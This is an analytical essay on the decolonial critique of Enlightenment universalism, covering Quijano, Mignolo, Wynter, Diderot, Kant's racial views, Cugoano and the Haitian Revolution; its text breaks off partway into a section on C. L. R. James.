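# Defences of Enlightenment universalism against the decolonial critique

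## The decolonial critique of universalism and what a defence must show

Enlightenment universalism is the view, associated with eighteenth-century European philosophers and revolutionaries, that certain claims about human beings hold for all of them. Its best-known expressions are the American Declaration of Independence of 1776, the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Since about 1990 a group of mostly Latin American thinkers has argued that such ideas are inseparable from European colonial power, an argument known as the decolonial critique. Its opponents include African philosophers, Marxists and cosmopolitan liberals, who extend moral concern to every human being regardless of nation or culture. Many of these opponents agree with the critics about what empire did but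 disagree about what that implies for universalism.

### Coloniality, many worlds and Man

The critique's central term, coloniality, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007), in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, first published in Spanish in 1991. He uses "colonialism" for formal political rule, which mostly ended with independence, and "coloniality" for the pattern of power and knowledge that colonial rule set up and that has outlasted it. The pattern is partly economic. European conquerors sorted people into categories such as "whites", "Indians" and "Negroes", and the capitalist economy then divided wage labour, serfdom and slavery along roughly the same lines. Quijano observes that the most exploited people today still come largely from the groups this sorting created. Colonisers also suppressed local ways of producing knowledge, imposed their own, and later taught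 these selectively to people they wanted to draw into their institutions.

Quijano also argues that European philosophy pictured knowledge as a relation between a knowing subject and an object of study, and that Europeans reserved the role of subject for themselves. The result, he argues, was a provincial outlook passed off as universal. He does not give up on universality, though, and wants an exchange between cultures that could support "another rationality which may legitimately pretend to some universality".

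Walter Mignolo, a semiotician who did much to spread Quijano's term, is more suspicious of the word. Mignolo (2011), in *Epistemic Disobedience and the Decolonial Option*, calls for "delinking", by which he means that thinkers should stop arguing inside categories inherited from Greek, Latin and the modern European languages, and start from the experience of conquered and enslaved people. The aim is a world in which many worlds fit, a phrase that Gahman, in *Key words*, traces to the Zapatistas, the peasant rebels who rose in Mexico in 1994. Decolonial writers call such a world the pluriverse. According to *Practices of Decoloniality* (2022), a review of a book by Mignolo and Catherine Walsh, it has room for Western thought but not for the Western construction of universality. More recently, Mignolo and Ndlovu Gastheni (2025), in *Decoloniality/Decolonization in the Twenty First Century*,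 declared that the era of abstract universals is closing. But anyone who recommends a world with room for many worlds recommends it to everybody, and must exclude any world that would crush the others, so the proposal contains at least one rule that holds for all.

A third idea is that a Western bourgeois conception of the human "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". The Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who makes this argument in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), calls this conception Man and distinguishes two forms of it. Renaissance humanists described the human being as a rational political subject (Man1). From the end of the eighteenth century, Europeans redefined this figure in biological terms (Man2).

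Decolonial thought overlaps with postcolonial theory, an older body of work on the cultural effects of empire. As *Postcolonial and decolonial dialogues* recounts, postcolonial theory developed around the work of Edward Said, Homi Bhabha and Gayatri Spivak and has tended to focus on culture, although much of it also deals with economic life. The decolonial school grew out of the work of Quijano, Mignolo and the feminist philosopher María Lugones. Its members date modernity from 1492, as Policar (2024) notes in *The Cultural Hegemony of Colonialism*, a review of Stéphane Dufoix's French survey of the field. They hold that Europe became modern through the conquest of America, so coloniality is part of modernity rather than a by-product of it. Mignolo also claims that the two fields have separate origins. He traces postcolonial theory to French post-structuralism, and decolonial thought to colonial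 subjects such as Waman Puma de Ayala, who sent a chronicle of Peru to the king of Spain in 1616. The fields are less separate than this suggests, since decolonial writers borrow freely from Spivak. Colpani, Mascat and Smiet, in *Postcolonial responses to decolonial interventions*, judge that the relationship between them has had too little scrutiny.

### The coloniality of human rights

One of those borrowers is Nelson Maldonado-Torres (2017), whose *On the Coloniality of Human Rights* is a good example of the critique applied to rights. He begins with Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* of 1486, which placed Man between God and the animals. On his reading, the eighteenth-century declarations of rights built on this new idea of the human. Europeans had drawn a secular line between the human and the divine, and also a colonial line between full human beings and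 people whose humanity was in doubt or came in degrees. He calls the latter the *damnés*, the condemned, a term from the Martinican psychiatrist and revolutionary Frantz Fanon. Maldonado-Torres argues that as long as the colonial line runs through the concept of the human, the language of human rights will often fail to counter colonialism or will assist it.

He also finds coloniality among activists and scholars. He complains that activists speak about the human more than they work with the condemned, and that historians such as Lynn Hunt present the history of rights as a steady advance in which criticism from the Third World can appear only as an excuse for dictators.

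His main source besides Fanon is the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire, who published his *Discourse on Colonialism* in 1950, two years after the Universal Declaration. Césaire held that respectable Europeans could not forgive Hitler for using on white people the methods they had reserved for Algerians, Indians and Africans. He called their outlook "pseudo-humanism" and accused it of having diminished the rights of man. A defender of universalism can argue that this accusation assumes the rights of man were originally broader. Maldonado-Torres replies that Césaire was a communist who did not simply want to extend liberal rights, and that when he left the French Communist Party in 1956 he asked for "a universal enriched by every particular". Maldonado-Torres himself allows colonised people to use human rights as a tactic, without being committed to them in principle.

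### Four charges

This literature mixes several accusations: that universals came from Europe (origin), that they left most people out (exclusion), that they hide particular interests (concealment), and that Europeans forced them on others (imposition). Each needs different evidence, so a critic could prove any one of them and fail to prove the rest.

The charge of origin is a claim about the history of ideas. In *Who Speaks for the “Human” in Human Rights?*, Mignolo (2009) states without qualification that European humanists of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries invented the concepts "man" and "human". Documents showing that others borrowed these concepts from Europe would support him, together with a failure to find anything comparable elsewhere. Independent statements of the same idea outside Europe would count against him, as would proof that colonised people helped to write the versions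 now in force. The charge is also in tension with Quijano's account, in which the colonial order as a whole produced the modern outlook and Europeans then presented it as exclusively theirs. If Quijano is right, the belief in a purely European origin is part of the myth.

Exclusion is much easier to document, through slave codes, voting rolls and the private opinions of constitution-makers. Quijano says that Enlightenment Europe did not extend the category "humanity" to non-Western peoples, or did so only formally. A defender gains little by disputing the general record and must argue that the exclusions contradicted the universalist principle, and that the excluded people could see the contradiction and use it.

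Mignolo's best example of concealment is Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Dominican theologian at Salamanca. Vitoria reasoned that ownership rests on natural law, that unbelief does not cancel natural law, and that the Indians therefore owned their land just as Spaniards owned theirs. But he never asked whether the peoples of the Americas related to land as property at all, and once everyone's land was property under a common law, Spaniards could look for lawful grounds to take it. Mignolo makes this point mainly through rhetorical questions, and evidence of how Aztec and Inca communities held land would strengthen it. His modern example is the Cold War, when human rights served largely to keep watch on communist states and on Third World countries outside the American camp. The charge of concealment depends on showing this kind of pattern, in which rules are enforced against rivals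 but not against allies. Cases in which a principle made its sponsors give up something they badly wanted to keep would weaken the charge. Even if the charge is proven, the principle may still be valid, because a complaint about selective enforcement assumes that the rule ought to bind both sides. Mignolo himself grants that human rights are both an imperial tool and a place to fight injustice.

Coercion, the suppression of alternatives, and outsiders deciding what people need would be evidence of imposition. Mignolo describes the European "civilizing mission" as the imposition of one model of humanity, and sees a milder successor in a Danish organisation that worked against violence in Guatemala so that a Danish company could invest there. The natural reply is that colonised people chose to adopt universal ideas. Policar, who thinks the critique reduces modernity to coloniality, cites the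 South American revolutionaries who translated Rousseau. They are a weak example because, as Mignolo points out, the leaders of those revolutions were mostly white men of European descent who defined humanity by contrast with Indians and Black people.

Quijano also has a reply to better examples. He says European culture was seductive because it gave access to power, and that colonial rule shaped the imagination of the people under it. A defender therefore cannot rely on adoption alone, and needs examples of people who took up these ideas to their own disadvantage, altered them, and turned them against those in power. But if critics treat every endorsement by a colonised person as a symptom of a colonised imagination, no evidence could count against the charge, and they end up discounting the judgement of the people they set out to hear.

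### Why origin does not settle validity

Many versions of the critique draw their conclusion directly from the first charge. In *What Could Human Rights Do?*, Benjamin Davis (2020) reads Mignolo as arguing that the particular origin of human rights belies their claim to universal application. This is a genetic argument, which judges an idea by its origin. The full argument runs as follows.

1. The idea of universal human rights arose in Europe, out of European history and European interests.
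2. An idea that arises out of one people's history and interests is valid only for that people.
3. Therefore universal human rights are valid only for Europeans.

Premise 1 may be at least partly true. The argument also depends on premise 2, which is false as a general rule. Indian mathematicians worked out decimal notation with a zero, and it gives correct sums in Lima. The premise would also invalidate Quijano's theory of coloniality, which he drew largely from Latin American history and then applied to the whole world.

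A critic can respond that morality is unlike arithmetic because nobody can check a right the way one checks a sum. This response also depends on the premise that a moral claim is valid in a community because the community accepts it. That premise is moral relativism, which serves anticolonialism poorly because it gives no grounds for condemning a conqueror whose own community approved of the conquest. Policar suspects decolonial thinkers of a similar relativism about knowledge, whether or not they accept the label. Maldonado-Torres, at least, expressly distinguishes the decolonial turn from cultural relativism.

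The origins of a belief do affect how much confidence it deserves. Suppose that the citizens of a trading nation came to believe in a natural right to trade because their merchants profited from it, and would have believed in it whether or not the belief was sound. Their conviction is then poor evidence for the right, and they need another argument. The same objection applies to appeals to self-evidence. Mignolo points out that the Universal Declaration presupposes that everybody accepts the category "human". A history of how narrowly Europeans used the word undermines that presumption. None of this shows that universalist claims are false, but their defenders must give reasons that don't depend on a distinguished ancestry or supposed general agreement.

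### When exclusion is part of the idea

The best decolonial argument does not rely on premise 2. According to Maldonado-Torres, the origin of ideas about the human "did not matter for Fanon", who judged them by their content and was as ready to set aside local tradition as European doctrine.

Maldonado-Torres rejects the common defence that the Enlightenment's declarations stated the right principle but applied it to too few people. On his reading of Fanon, colonialism was the "primary ground" of the most widespread modern understandings of humanity, not a "slight deviation" on the way to equality. Wynter argues that the idea of the subhuman became part of what "human" meant. In her account, human groups have always defined themselves by contrast with something else, such as gods or ancestors. Christian Europe contrasted the true believer with the heretic and the infidel. When humanists replaced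 the believer with the rational subject, they needed a new contrast, and the conquered peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans became that contrast, first as irrational and later as less evolved.

If this is correct, including more people will not fix the fault, because they will be judged by a standard set by those already included. Maldonado-Torres counts diversity, inclusion and development among the forms of coloniality because they regulate how fast the condemned may approach "civilisation". The essay *Are we all Human?* extends the criticism to Immanuel Kant, whose writings on race ranked the peoples of the world, and argues that his universalism is founded on a hierarchy.

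A defence of universalism must show that its principles were badly applied rather than bad in themselves. The wording of a principle and the good intentions of philosophers prove little here. "No human being may own another" makes sense without a class of subhumans, but the critic can answer that exclusion operates through the tests for who counts as human, such as reason, property or European manners. What excluded people did with the principle is more informative. Either they had to pass those tests before they could claim the rights of man, or they rejected the tests and claimed the rights anyway. If the claim still worked for them without the tests, the principle did not depend on exclusion. If every extension of the principle to more people brought a new ranking, the critics are right that exclusion is part of its content. A defence therefore has to find cases in the history of slavery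 and empire where the claim worked without the tests.

The critics also have claims to support. Wynter's history, if sound, establishes that Europeans *formed* their idea of Man through a contrast with colonised peoples. She needs further evidence that the idea still contains that contrast, and without that evidence the argument becomes the genetic one again. Maldonado-Torres concedes that the dominant Western concept of the human was always contested, so he must explain why the racist strand, rather than the dissenting ones, defines the concept.

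The two sides are closer than they can seem, because decolonial critics also make universal claims. Maldonado-Torres wants to ground "whatever is universal in humanity" in the struggles of the colonised. Wynter writes on behalf of the whole species. Even Mignolo, who warns against offering any new definition of the human, hopes for societies whose principles prevent ranking among people "supposed to be equal by birth". Equality by birth is a claim about everyone. Much of the quarrel with these writers is therefore over who may formulate universal claims and by what process.

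### Moral and explanatory universalism

The rights discussed so far fall under moral universalism, the view that some moral claims hold for every human being. Decolonial writers also attack explanatory universalism, the view that some concepts, such as capital or class interest, explain societies everywhere. Quijano objects to the picture of history as a single line from savage to rational and from precapitalism to capitalism, with Europe at the head. He criticizes Marxists too, and argues that Lenin's idea that intellectuals must bring class-consciousness to the workers repeats an old image of society as a body whose brain rules its limbs. Dufoix, whom Policar quotes, connects the two universalisms by arguing that the universalism of science, which supposes that concepts apply equally in all regions of the world, builds on that of reason and rights.

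Universal moral claims depend only loosely on universal theories of society. A historian can doubt that class interest explains caste in India and still hold that untouchability wrongs those who suffer it. Conversely, a Marxist who thinks capital works the same way in Lagos as in Lyon can dismiss human rights as ideology. Refuting either of them on one point would not refute them on the other. A right against torture or starvation does assume that human bodies and minds are alike enough for these things to harm anyone. But this is a far weaker assumption than a general theory of history, and a defender of basic rights can make it without deciding how well European social science applies outside Europe.

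## Diderot, Kant and Cugoano on empire and slavery

In the late eighteenth century, several leading European philosophers used universal moral principles to attack European empires. Muthu (2003), in *Enlightenment Against Empire*, calls this a historical anomaly. For the previous three hundred years, almost every prominent European thinker had either favoured imperialism or taken no clear position on it, and most of these philosophers' successors favoured it again. Even Bartolomé de las Casas, who denounced Spanish cruelty in the sixteenth century, objected only to abuses of imperial power. Those who objected to the imperial mission itself included Denis Diderot, Immanuel Kant, Johann Gottfried Herder, Jeremy Bentham and the Marquis de Condorcet. Anyone who holds that Enlightenment universalism was a cover for colonial interests has to explain why these philosophers opposed empire.

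### Diderot's case against conquest

Diderot, who co-edited the French *Encyclopédie*, published most of his attack on empire anonymously in the *Histoire des deux Indes*, a history of European trade and conquest in Asia, Africa and the Americas. The abbé Guillaume-Thomas Raynal alone signed the book. Diderot had already spent time in prison for a supposedly blasphemous work, and anonymity let him write freely. He contributed roughly 700 pages to the ten-volume edition of 1780. The Paris courts ordered every known copy burned, but the book still went through some thirty editions in seventeen years. Scholars had long suspected that Diderot contributed to it, but according to the editorial preface to Diderot's *Extracts from the Histoire des Deux Indes* (2012), they could measure how much only after manuscripts turned up in the Fonds Vandeul collection.

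Diderot's rules for settlement depend on who already lives in a place. Anyone may settle empty land. Where people occupy only part of a territory, newcomers may take the empty part, provided that the inhabitants can survive without it and that the newcomers live as peaceful neighbours. In a fully inhabited country, foreigners may at most trade, and the inhabitants may refuse even that. Diderot thought China did no wrong when it shut Europeans out, because they were too dangerous as guests. Europeans often justified wars of conquest by pointing to future threats, and he used the same argument to defend the people they threatened. If a settler builds a stockade and stores weapons, his neighbours may destroy them before he attacks. Diderot thought a settler who seizes property, dictates laws or takes slaves deserves no more pity than a tiger.

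To explain why Europeans behaved so much worse abroad than at home, Diderot compares national character to a mask that loosens with distance from the capital and falls off at the frontier. Beyond the equator, he writes, a man is no longer English, Dutch or French but "a domestic tiger returning to the forest". As Muthu points out, Diderot is describing the coloniser as a human being without society, which is how European writers had usually described the native peoples of America.

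He also discusses the Bengal famine of 1769–70. Some people blamed it on the East India Company's monopoly, which Diderot thought was hard to prove. He still condemned the English for looking after themselves during a drought, when they had millions of lives in their power.

Diderot's best-known attack on conquest is a work of fiction, the *Supplement to Bougainville's Voyage*. The explorer Louis-Antoine de Bougainville had published an account of his visit to Tahiti, and Diderot had turned his review of it into a dialogue by October 1772, according to the preface to *The Supplément au Voyage de Bougainville* (2012). Few people read the dialogue in his lifetime. In it, an old Tahitian confronts the departing captain over a strip of metal on which the French have written that the island is theirs. He asks what Bougainville would say if a Tahitian landed in France and carved the same claim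 into a tree. The argument rests on reciprocity, since a rule that lets France take Tahiti also lets Tahiti take France. The Tahitians can use it without first proving that they are rational, Christian or well-mannered. The old man says only that the Tahitian is Bougainville's brother, and he declines to exchange what the French call ignorance for their "useless enlightenment".

Diderot invented the old man, and a critic can object that the words are still a Parisian's. The speech also ignores what the island's women think. The old man complains that the French have corrupted the wives and daughters, but he says that these women belong to all the men in common.

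Diderot's work was not typical of French writing either. *Doux commerce, commerce odieux* reports the historian Jean Ehrard's finding that only 33 of the *Encyclopédie*'s 72,000 articles explicitly mention the slave trade. Louis Sala-Molins, a severe critic of the Enlightenment's record on slavery, complains in the same work that modern scholars still read the eighteenth century as if it had no slaves. But he and the historian Yves Benot grant that no reader of the *Histoire* could overlook the slave trade.

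### Muthu on shared humanity and cultural difference

Muthu argues that believing all people are human and therefore equal was not enough to lead these writers to oppose empire. Jurists such as Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel, and admirers of the "noble savage", had accepted that the peoples of the Americas were human. They even considered them the most purely human people on earth, because they supposed that Amerindians lived by nature alone. Yet they gave Amerindians very little moral protection against European power.

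Muthu's explanation is that a purely natural human being has no institutions for a conqueror to violate and no way of life to destroy. The Baron de Lahontan, a French officer who lived in Quebec and studied the Huron, praised their natural virtue at length but also supported colonial policies that would have ruined their society. Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the "savage" to attack European inequality but never criticized imperialism in a sustained way.

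Diderot, Kant and Herder, in different ways, redefined human beings as natural makers of customs, laws, skills and beliefs, a trait that Muthu calls cultural agency. On this view, peoples differ because they exercise this shared capacity in different surroundings. Diderot writes that a man becomes a herder or a farmer depending on the soil he lives on, so it makes no sense to rank herding peoples below farming ones. This removes a standard excuse for empire, that Europeans were bringing culture to peoples who had none.

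Diderot still condemned particular practices, including the caste system in India and absolute monarchy in Europe. He judged them by what he called the general will of humanity, a disposition toward respect and reciprocity that grows out of the resentment everyone feels at injustice. Muthu calls this position "partial incommensurability", meaning that people can judge a law or a custom across borders but cannot rank whole ways of life. He adds that this view was not multiculturalism in the present sense, because eighteenth-century writers did not yet speak of "cultures" in the plural.

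The Tahitian dialogue is weaker evidence for this reading than the *Histoire*, where Diderot says in his own voice that human beings have never lived in isolation and carry a "seed of sociability". In the dialogue, the old man says that his people follow the pure instinct of nature, which is what Lahontan would have had him say. Muthu replies that Diderot makes fun of his own idealised island and that Tahitian sexual customs turn out to be deliberate arrangements with social purposes.

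If Muthu is right, Sylvia Wynter's account of Man needs to be amended but not rejected. The natural man that Muthu describes is a clear example of the demeaning definitions she has in mind, especially because many who used the figure meant it as praise. But Muthu also shows that a rival conception of the human was available in the same decades and that its proponents used it to argue against conquest.

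### Kant's narrow right of hospitality

Kant treated the subject as a question of law. His essay *On Perpetual Peace* (1795; English translation by Ian Johnston, 2012) takes the form of a treaty. Its third definitive article limits cosmopolitan right, the law governing dealings between peoples and foreigners, to "universal hospitality".

Kant argues that because the earth is a globe, people cannot scatter for ever and must eventually put up with living near one another. He adds that nobody originally had a better claim than anybody else to a particular spot. Everyone may therefore approach strangers and offer to deal with them, and the strangers may not treat a peaceful visitor as an enemy. They may turn him away as long as this does not cause his death, and he can stay as a guest only if they agree. *Kant's Condition of Hospitality* (2026) describes this as a right of visit whose main use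 is to prevent conflict in ordinary contacts such as trade, work and study.

A broader right than Kant's would have suited conquerors. Francisco de Vitoria defended Indian ownership, but he also gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade in the Americas, and he allowed them to go to war if the inhabitants obstructed it. Kant's version gives no such grounds for war, because under it a people that refuses to trade wrongs nobody.

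Kant's first examples of inhospitality are the pirates of the Barbary Coast and Bedouin robbers. He then says the trading states of Europe are worse. They treated visiting a country as the same thing as conquering it, and they regarded America, the Spice Islands and the Cape as lands without owners because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. In India they used trading posts as a pretext to bring in troops, and war and famine followed. Kant thinks China and Japan were wise to restrict entry. Muthu thinks Kant probably took the point about China from Diderot's pages in the *Histoire*.

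Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant added that settlers on land used by herding or hunting peoples need a contract, and may not exploit the other side's ignorance to get one. He rejected the excuse that colonisation spreads civilisation. *Kant's Anti-Colonialism Based on the Limited Scope of the Individual Right* places colonialism at the centre of his cosmopolitan law, and cites as background his passionate defence of American independence against an English friend named Green. The American example is weak evidence of anti-colonialism, since the rebels were themselves colonists and many of them owned slaves. Kant's own country, Prussia, also had little to lose from his position, because it had no overseas colonies in 1795. The legal argument is better evidence, since it gives Khoikhoi herders and Native American hunters rights that European states must respect whether or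 not these peoples adopt European manners.

### Condorcet and Cugoano on slavery

Condorcet, a mathematician, published his *Reflections on the Slavery of Negroes* in 1781 under the name of an imaginary Swiss pastor. He addressed the enslaved as brothers to whom nature had given the same mind, reason and virtues as whites. He argued that slavery was a crime worse than theft, so a state that abolished it would owe the slaveholders nothing. But he proposed to spread emancipation over about seventy years, partly because he believed that slavery had left its victims unfit for immediate freedom. Sala-Molins has attacked this delay with some justice, since Condorcet stated a right without conditions and then proposed that enslaved people wait for it until others judged them ready. Condorcet also expected the peoples outside Europe to become Europe's pupils. Diderot did not share this idea of progress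 along a single line, and Aníbal Quijano later criticised it.

Ottobah Cugoano had been a slave himself. He came from a well-connected Fante family in what is now Ghana. When he was about thirteen, kidnappers seized him in the woods, where he was with other children, and slave traders shipped him to Grenada. In 1772 an Englishman brought him to London, where he gained his freedom, worked as a servant and helped to found the Sons of Africa, a group of Black abolitionists. He published *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* in 1787, and the Open Anthology of The American Revolution reprints it.

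1. God made all nations "of one blood", so there is no inferior human species.
2. Differences of colour come from climate and circumstance and have no bearing on anyone's rights.
3. Africans therefore have the same natural right to liberty as everybody else.
4. To take away a person's liberty is robbery, and whoever buys a slave buys stolen goods.

Like Condorcet, Cugoano concluded that slaveholders could not demand compensation. He did not make the right depend on education or intelligence either. He wrote that Africans were less learned than Europeans but just as wise, and that in any case it was villainy to treat people as cattle "however ignorant they may be". He went further than white abolitionists in assigning blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano* explains that he accused the king, Parliament and the Church of England, and held responsible every Briton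 who knew about slavery and did nothing to stop it.

Philosophers disagree about where Cugoano got his idea of liberty. Anthony Bogues and others think that he extended a European concept of natural rights to everyone. Adam Dahl and Chike Jeffers describe his thought as a mixture of European and African ideas. Cugoano denied that Europeans understood liberty best. He wrote that the people of Guinea loved their freedom as much as Britons did, and that they had more of it in one respect, because their poor did not go hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Dahl and Jeffers's reading because a boy kidnapped at thirteen can hardly have known much West African political thought. It instead describes Cugoano as an original thinker within eighteenth-century European philosophy. On any of these readings, an African helped to formulate universal rights, which weakens the charge that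 they are purely European. His first premise isn't distinctively European either, since it comes from the New Testament, which early Christians wrote in the eastern Mediterranean.

Cugoano's practical proposals are less appealing than his argument. He called for total and immediate abolition, but his detailed plan would immediately free only people who had been enslaved for more than seven years, had some knowledge of Christianity and had behaved decently. Everyone else would first serve a period of "lawful servitude". Many scholars see these conditions as a concession to his readers, but Johan Olsthoorn argues that he meant them. Cugoano also described slavery in his own country, mostly of debtors and prisoners of war, as different and milder. He wanted Britain's navy to suppress the slave trade and Britons to teach Africans religion and justice. In *Cugoano Calls for a Righteous Empire*,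 Brycchan Carey interprets this as a hope that the British Empire could become a force against slavery. Cugoano's book therefore does include tests that decolonial critics object to, such as Christian instruction and good behaviour, but he uses them to set the timing of emancipation and not in his argument for the right to liberty.

### Neiman's use of the record

Susan Neiman, an American philosopher who directs the Einstein Forum in Potsdam, uses this history in a political argument in *Left Is Not Woke* (2023). She argues that the left has always rested on universalism, a distinction between justice and power, and the belief that progress is possible, and that many people who call themselves progressive have given up all three. She thinks this is partly because they have accepted a false story about the Enlightenment. In her account, Enlightenment thinkers were among the first to attack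 Eurocentrism and colonialism, and they did so on universalist grounds. She cites Diderot's attacks on conquest and Kant's praise for China and Japan, and maintains that postcolonial critics use an argument inherited from the thinkers they accuse.

Diderot's passage on the tiger and Kant's on the Spice Islands support Neiman's main point that Enlightenment universalism was not, as such, a defence of empire. But Muthu, who assembled much of the evidence, is more cautious. He declines to defend "the" Enlightenment, which he treats as a period full of conflicting opinions, and he reports that rulers, merchants and later philosophers almost entirely ignored its anti-imperialists. Opponents of slavery had more success. Neiman can therefore show that universal principles supplied good arguments against empire, but this record does not show that they restrained it.

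### Kant's racial hierarchy

The hardest objection to this line of defence concerns Kant, who for much of his career taught that the human races differ in ability and that whites rank highest. In 1764 he dismissed a Black man's remark by noting that the man was black from head to foot. The published version of his lectures on physical geography places whites first, Asians below them, Africans far lower and some of the peoples of America at the bottom.

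Cugoano and Kant took opposite sides on the claims of James Tobin, a defender of the West Indian planters. Cugoano wrote his 1787 book partly as a reply to Tobin's 1785 pamphlet against the abolitionist James Ramsay. In an essay on race published in 1788, Kant used a German version of Tobin's remarks as evidence that freed Black people did not take up regular work, and inferred that they lacked an inner drive to activity. Kant agreed with Cugoano that all human beings belong to one species with a common origin. But Cugoano inferred equal rights from this, while Kant, at that date, combined it with a ranking of races.

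The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze made race central to the study of Kant with *The Color of Reason* (1995). He relied chiefly on Kant's lectures on anthropology and geography and his remarks of 1764. In Eze's reading, Kant thought that people become fully human by developing themselves through reason, and that this takes a talent nature gave in full only to whites. The universal human being of Kant's ethics would then be a white man. The lectures are imperfect evidence, because much of what survives comes from students' notes or later editors, but the essays Kant published himself also contain the racial hierarchy.

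Charles Mills, a Jamaican philosopher, took the argument further in *Kant's Untermenschen* (2005). For Kant, respect is owed to persons, and being a person depends on rational self-government. He also says that Africans and Native Americans have little capacity to govern themselves. Mills concluded that Kant divided humanity into persons and "subpersons", and reserved equal respect for persons. This would explain how Kant could hold both sets of views without noticing a conflict. Mills had to infer this division, since Kant nowhere writes that Black people are not persons. The inference also fits badly with Kant's legal writings of the 1790s, in which non-European peoples can hold land, make binding contracts and suffer injustice at European hands.

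Pauline Kleingeld starts from those writings. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* (2007), she accepts that Kant defended a racial hierarchy in the 1780s and that it contradicted his moral principle, but argues that he gave it up during the following decade. Her evidence includes the articles on cosmopolitan right, draft notes for the 1795 essay in which he condemns the enslavement of Africans, and his *Anthropology* of 1798, whose short section on race omits the ranking. She also points to small changes of tone. *On Perpetual Peace* mentions the martial courage of Native Americans alongside that of medieval European knights, where Kant had earlier described Native Americans as feeble and passionless. However, Kant never said that he had changed his mind, and in 1802 an editor published the geography lectures, with the hierarchy in them, under Kant's name and with his permission.

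Huaping Lu-Adler rejects the assumption that Kant had a contradiction to resolve. In *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023) she looks at his work as a whole, including the courses in geography and anthropology that he taught for some forty years. Kant's pure moral philosophy concerns rational beings in general, without reference to race. His racial claims belong to the empirical study of human beings, where he asks which groups are likely to carry civilisation forward. Someone can consistently believe that every human being has dignity and that only white people will drive progress, and in her view Kant believed both. She has argued elsewhere that his late criticism of slavery does not make him a racial egalitarian.

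The 1795 essay gives her some support. Kant calls the Caribbean sugar islands the seat of "the most horrific and deliberate slavery", but then complains that they earn no real profit and serve to train sailors for more wars in Europe. He does not say what anyone owes the enslaved. He also mentions the contempt "we" feel for savages who prefer lawless freedom to law, although his purpose there is to show that European states behave no better.

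Kleingeld explains the legal texts better, and Lu-Adler better explains Kant's silence. Someone can grant foreign peoples full rights against invaders and still think them less gifted, and nothing Kant published in the 1790s rules out that he did. Lu-Adler's reading both helps and hurts the defence of universalism. If the principle of equal dignity is logically compatible with a racial ranking, then it doesn't contain one, and a reader can keep the principle unchanged and reject the ranking. But her reading undermines the hope that accepting the principle is enough to correct prejudice, since Kant taught it for years alongside the hierarchy, apparently without discomfort. Cugoano in London and, a few years later, the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had more reason to notice the gap, and they corrected it.

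### Dhawan on norms that critics cannot do without

Nikita Dhawan, a political theorist in Dresden, accepts much of the decolonial critique of the Enlightenment but wants to keep its norms. Dhawan (2026), in *Rescuing the Enlightenment from the Europeans*, asks who financed the Age of Reason and traces its ties to colonial wealth. She also observes that critics of empire must argue in terms of human rights, democracy, sovereignty and international law, the same norms they are criticising. She concludes that critics of empire should neither renounce the Enlightenment nor endorse it unconditionally. A German edition came out in 2024, when critics on the right and some liberals were accusing postcolonial scholars of hostility to the Enlightenment, according to TU Dresden's *Rescuing the Enlightenment from Europe* (2024). Freitag (2026), in *Can the Enlightenment still be saved*, opens her review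 of the book with Jacques Derrida's apt remark that anyone who wants to preserve reason must allow people to rethink it reasonably.

Unlike Neiman, Dhawan does not rest her case on the philosophers' good record. Her position also differs from Walter Mignolo's call to "delink" from European categories. Her closing chapter takes up "affirmative sabotage", Gayatri Spivak's phrase for learning a dominant tradition thoroughly enough to turn it against its original uses.

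Critics' need for these norms does not show that the norms are valid. They might use the language of rights only because courts and governments respond to it, which is the tactical use that Nelson Maldonado-Torres allows. Dhawan's case is stronger where the criticism itself depends on the norm. Critics who complain that Kant reserved equal respect for whites assume that he owed it to everyone. Mills came to accept something close to this in *Black Radical Kantianism* (2018), where he kept Kant's principle of equal respect for persons and reworked it around the people whom racism had treated as less than persons.

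## The Haitian Revolution and the rights of man

In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, in western Hispaniola, had about 465,000 enslaved people and 60,000 free people, of whom roughly half were white and the rest of African or mixed descent. The enslaved people rebelled in August 1791, and by January 1804 they had ended slavery, defeated a French army and founded Haiti. Defenders of universalism often treat the revolution as their best case because people whom France had left out of the rights of man appear to have claimed those rights and won, though the surviving documents only partly support this account.

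### Whom the 1789 Declaration left out

The French National Assembly approved the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen on 26 August 1789. Under its first article, men are born and remain free and equal in rights. The second lists these rights as liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression. The deputies did not extend full citizenship to women, and they left slavery in place. World History Commons recounts that their decree of March 1790 ignored the political rights of free people of colour in the colonies. About 350 free men of colour rebelled that October, and the authorities executed their leaders, including Vincent Ogé. In May 1791 the Assembly gave political rights to those whose parents had both been free, a few hundred people. White colonists vowed to resist even this limited measure.

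In *Que reste de l’universel ?* (2019), the French philosopher Céline Spector defends the Declaration against postcolonial and decolonial critics. She answers the objection about tests of reason and civilisation, as well as the objection that the Declaration's right to property helped settlers dispossess peoples who held land in common.

Spector replies that philosophers from Locke to Condorcet ascribed natural rights to human beings of every race, as creatures who feel, have basic needs and use reason to meet them. In her view, the critics confuse what a right contains with who gets to enjoy it. She quotes Condorcet's remark of 1790 that either no human being has any true rights or all have the same ones. She also argues that philosophers defended private property mainly against absolute monarchs, and that the drafters of the Declaration disagreed about including it. She adds that the Convention,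 the French assembly of 1792–95, abolished slavery in February 1794 despite heavy lobbying by slave traders and colonists, and not only for military reasons.

Her further claim that the philosophy of human rights never served to justify racial exploitation is too strong. Planters could also appeal to the Declaration, because it protected property alongside liberty and they regarded enslaved people as their property. The vote of 1794 is not evidence of what the principles would have achieved on their own, because by then the enslaved of Saint-Domingue had been fighting for two and a half years.

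### James, Trouillot and Getachew

In the classic account, *The Black Jacobins* (1938), the Trinidadian Marxist C. L. R. James argues that the enslaved applied liberty and equality more consistently than the French revolutionaries who proclaimed them. Susan Buck-Morss takes a similar view in *Hegel, Haiti, and Universal History* (2009), and also argues that Hegel had Haiti in mind when he wrote about the struggle between master and slave. If James is right, the insurgents' documents should appeal to French principles, and the insurgents should keep those principles when French leaders abandon them.

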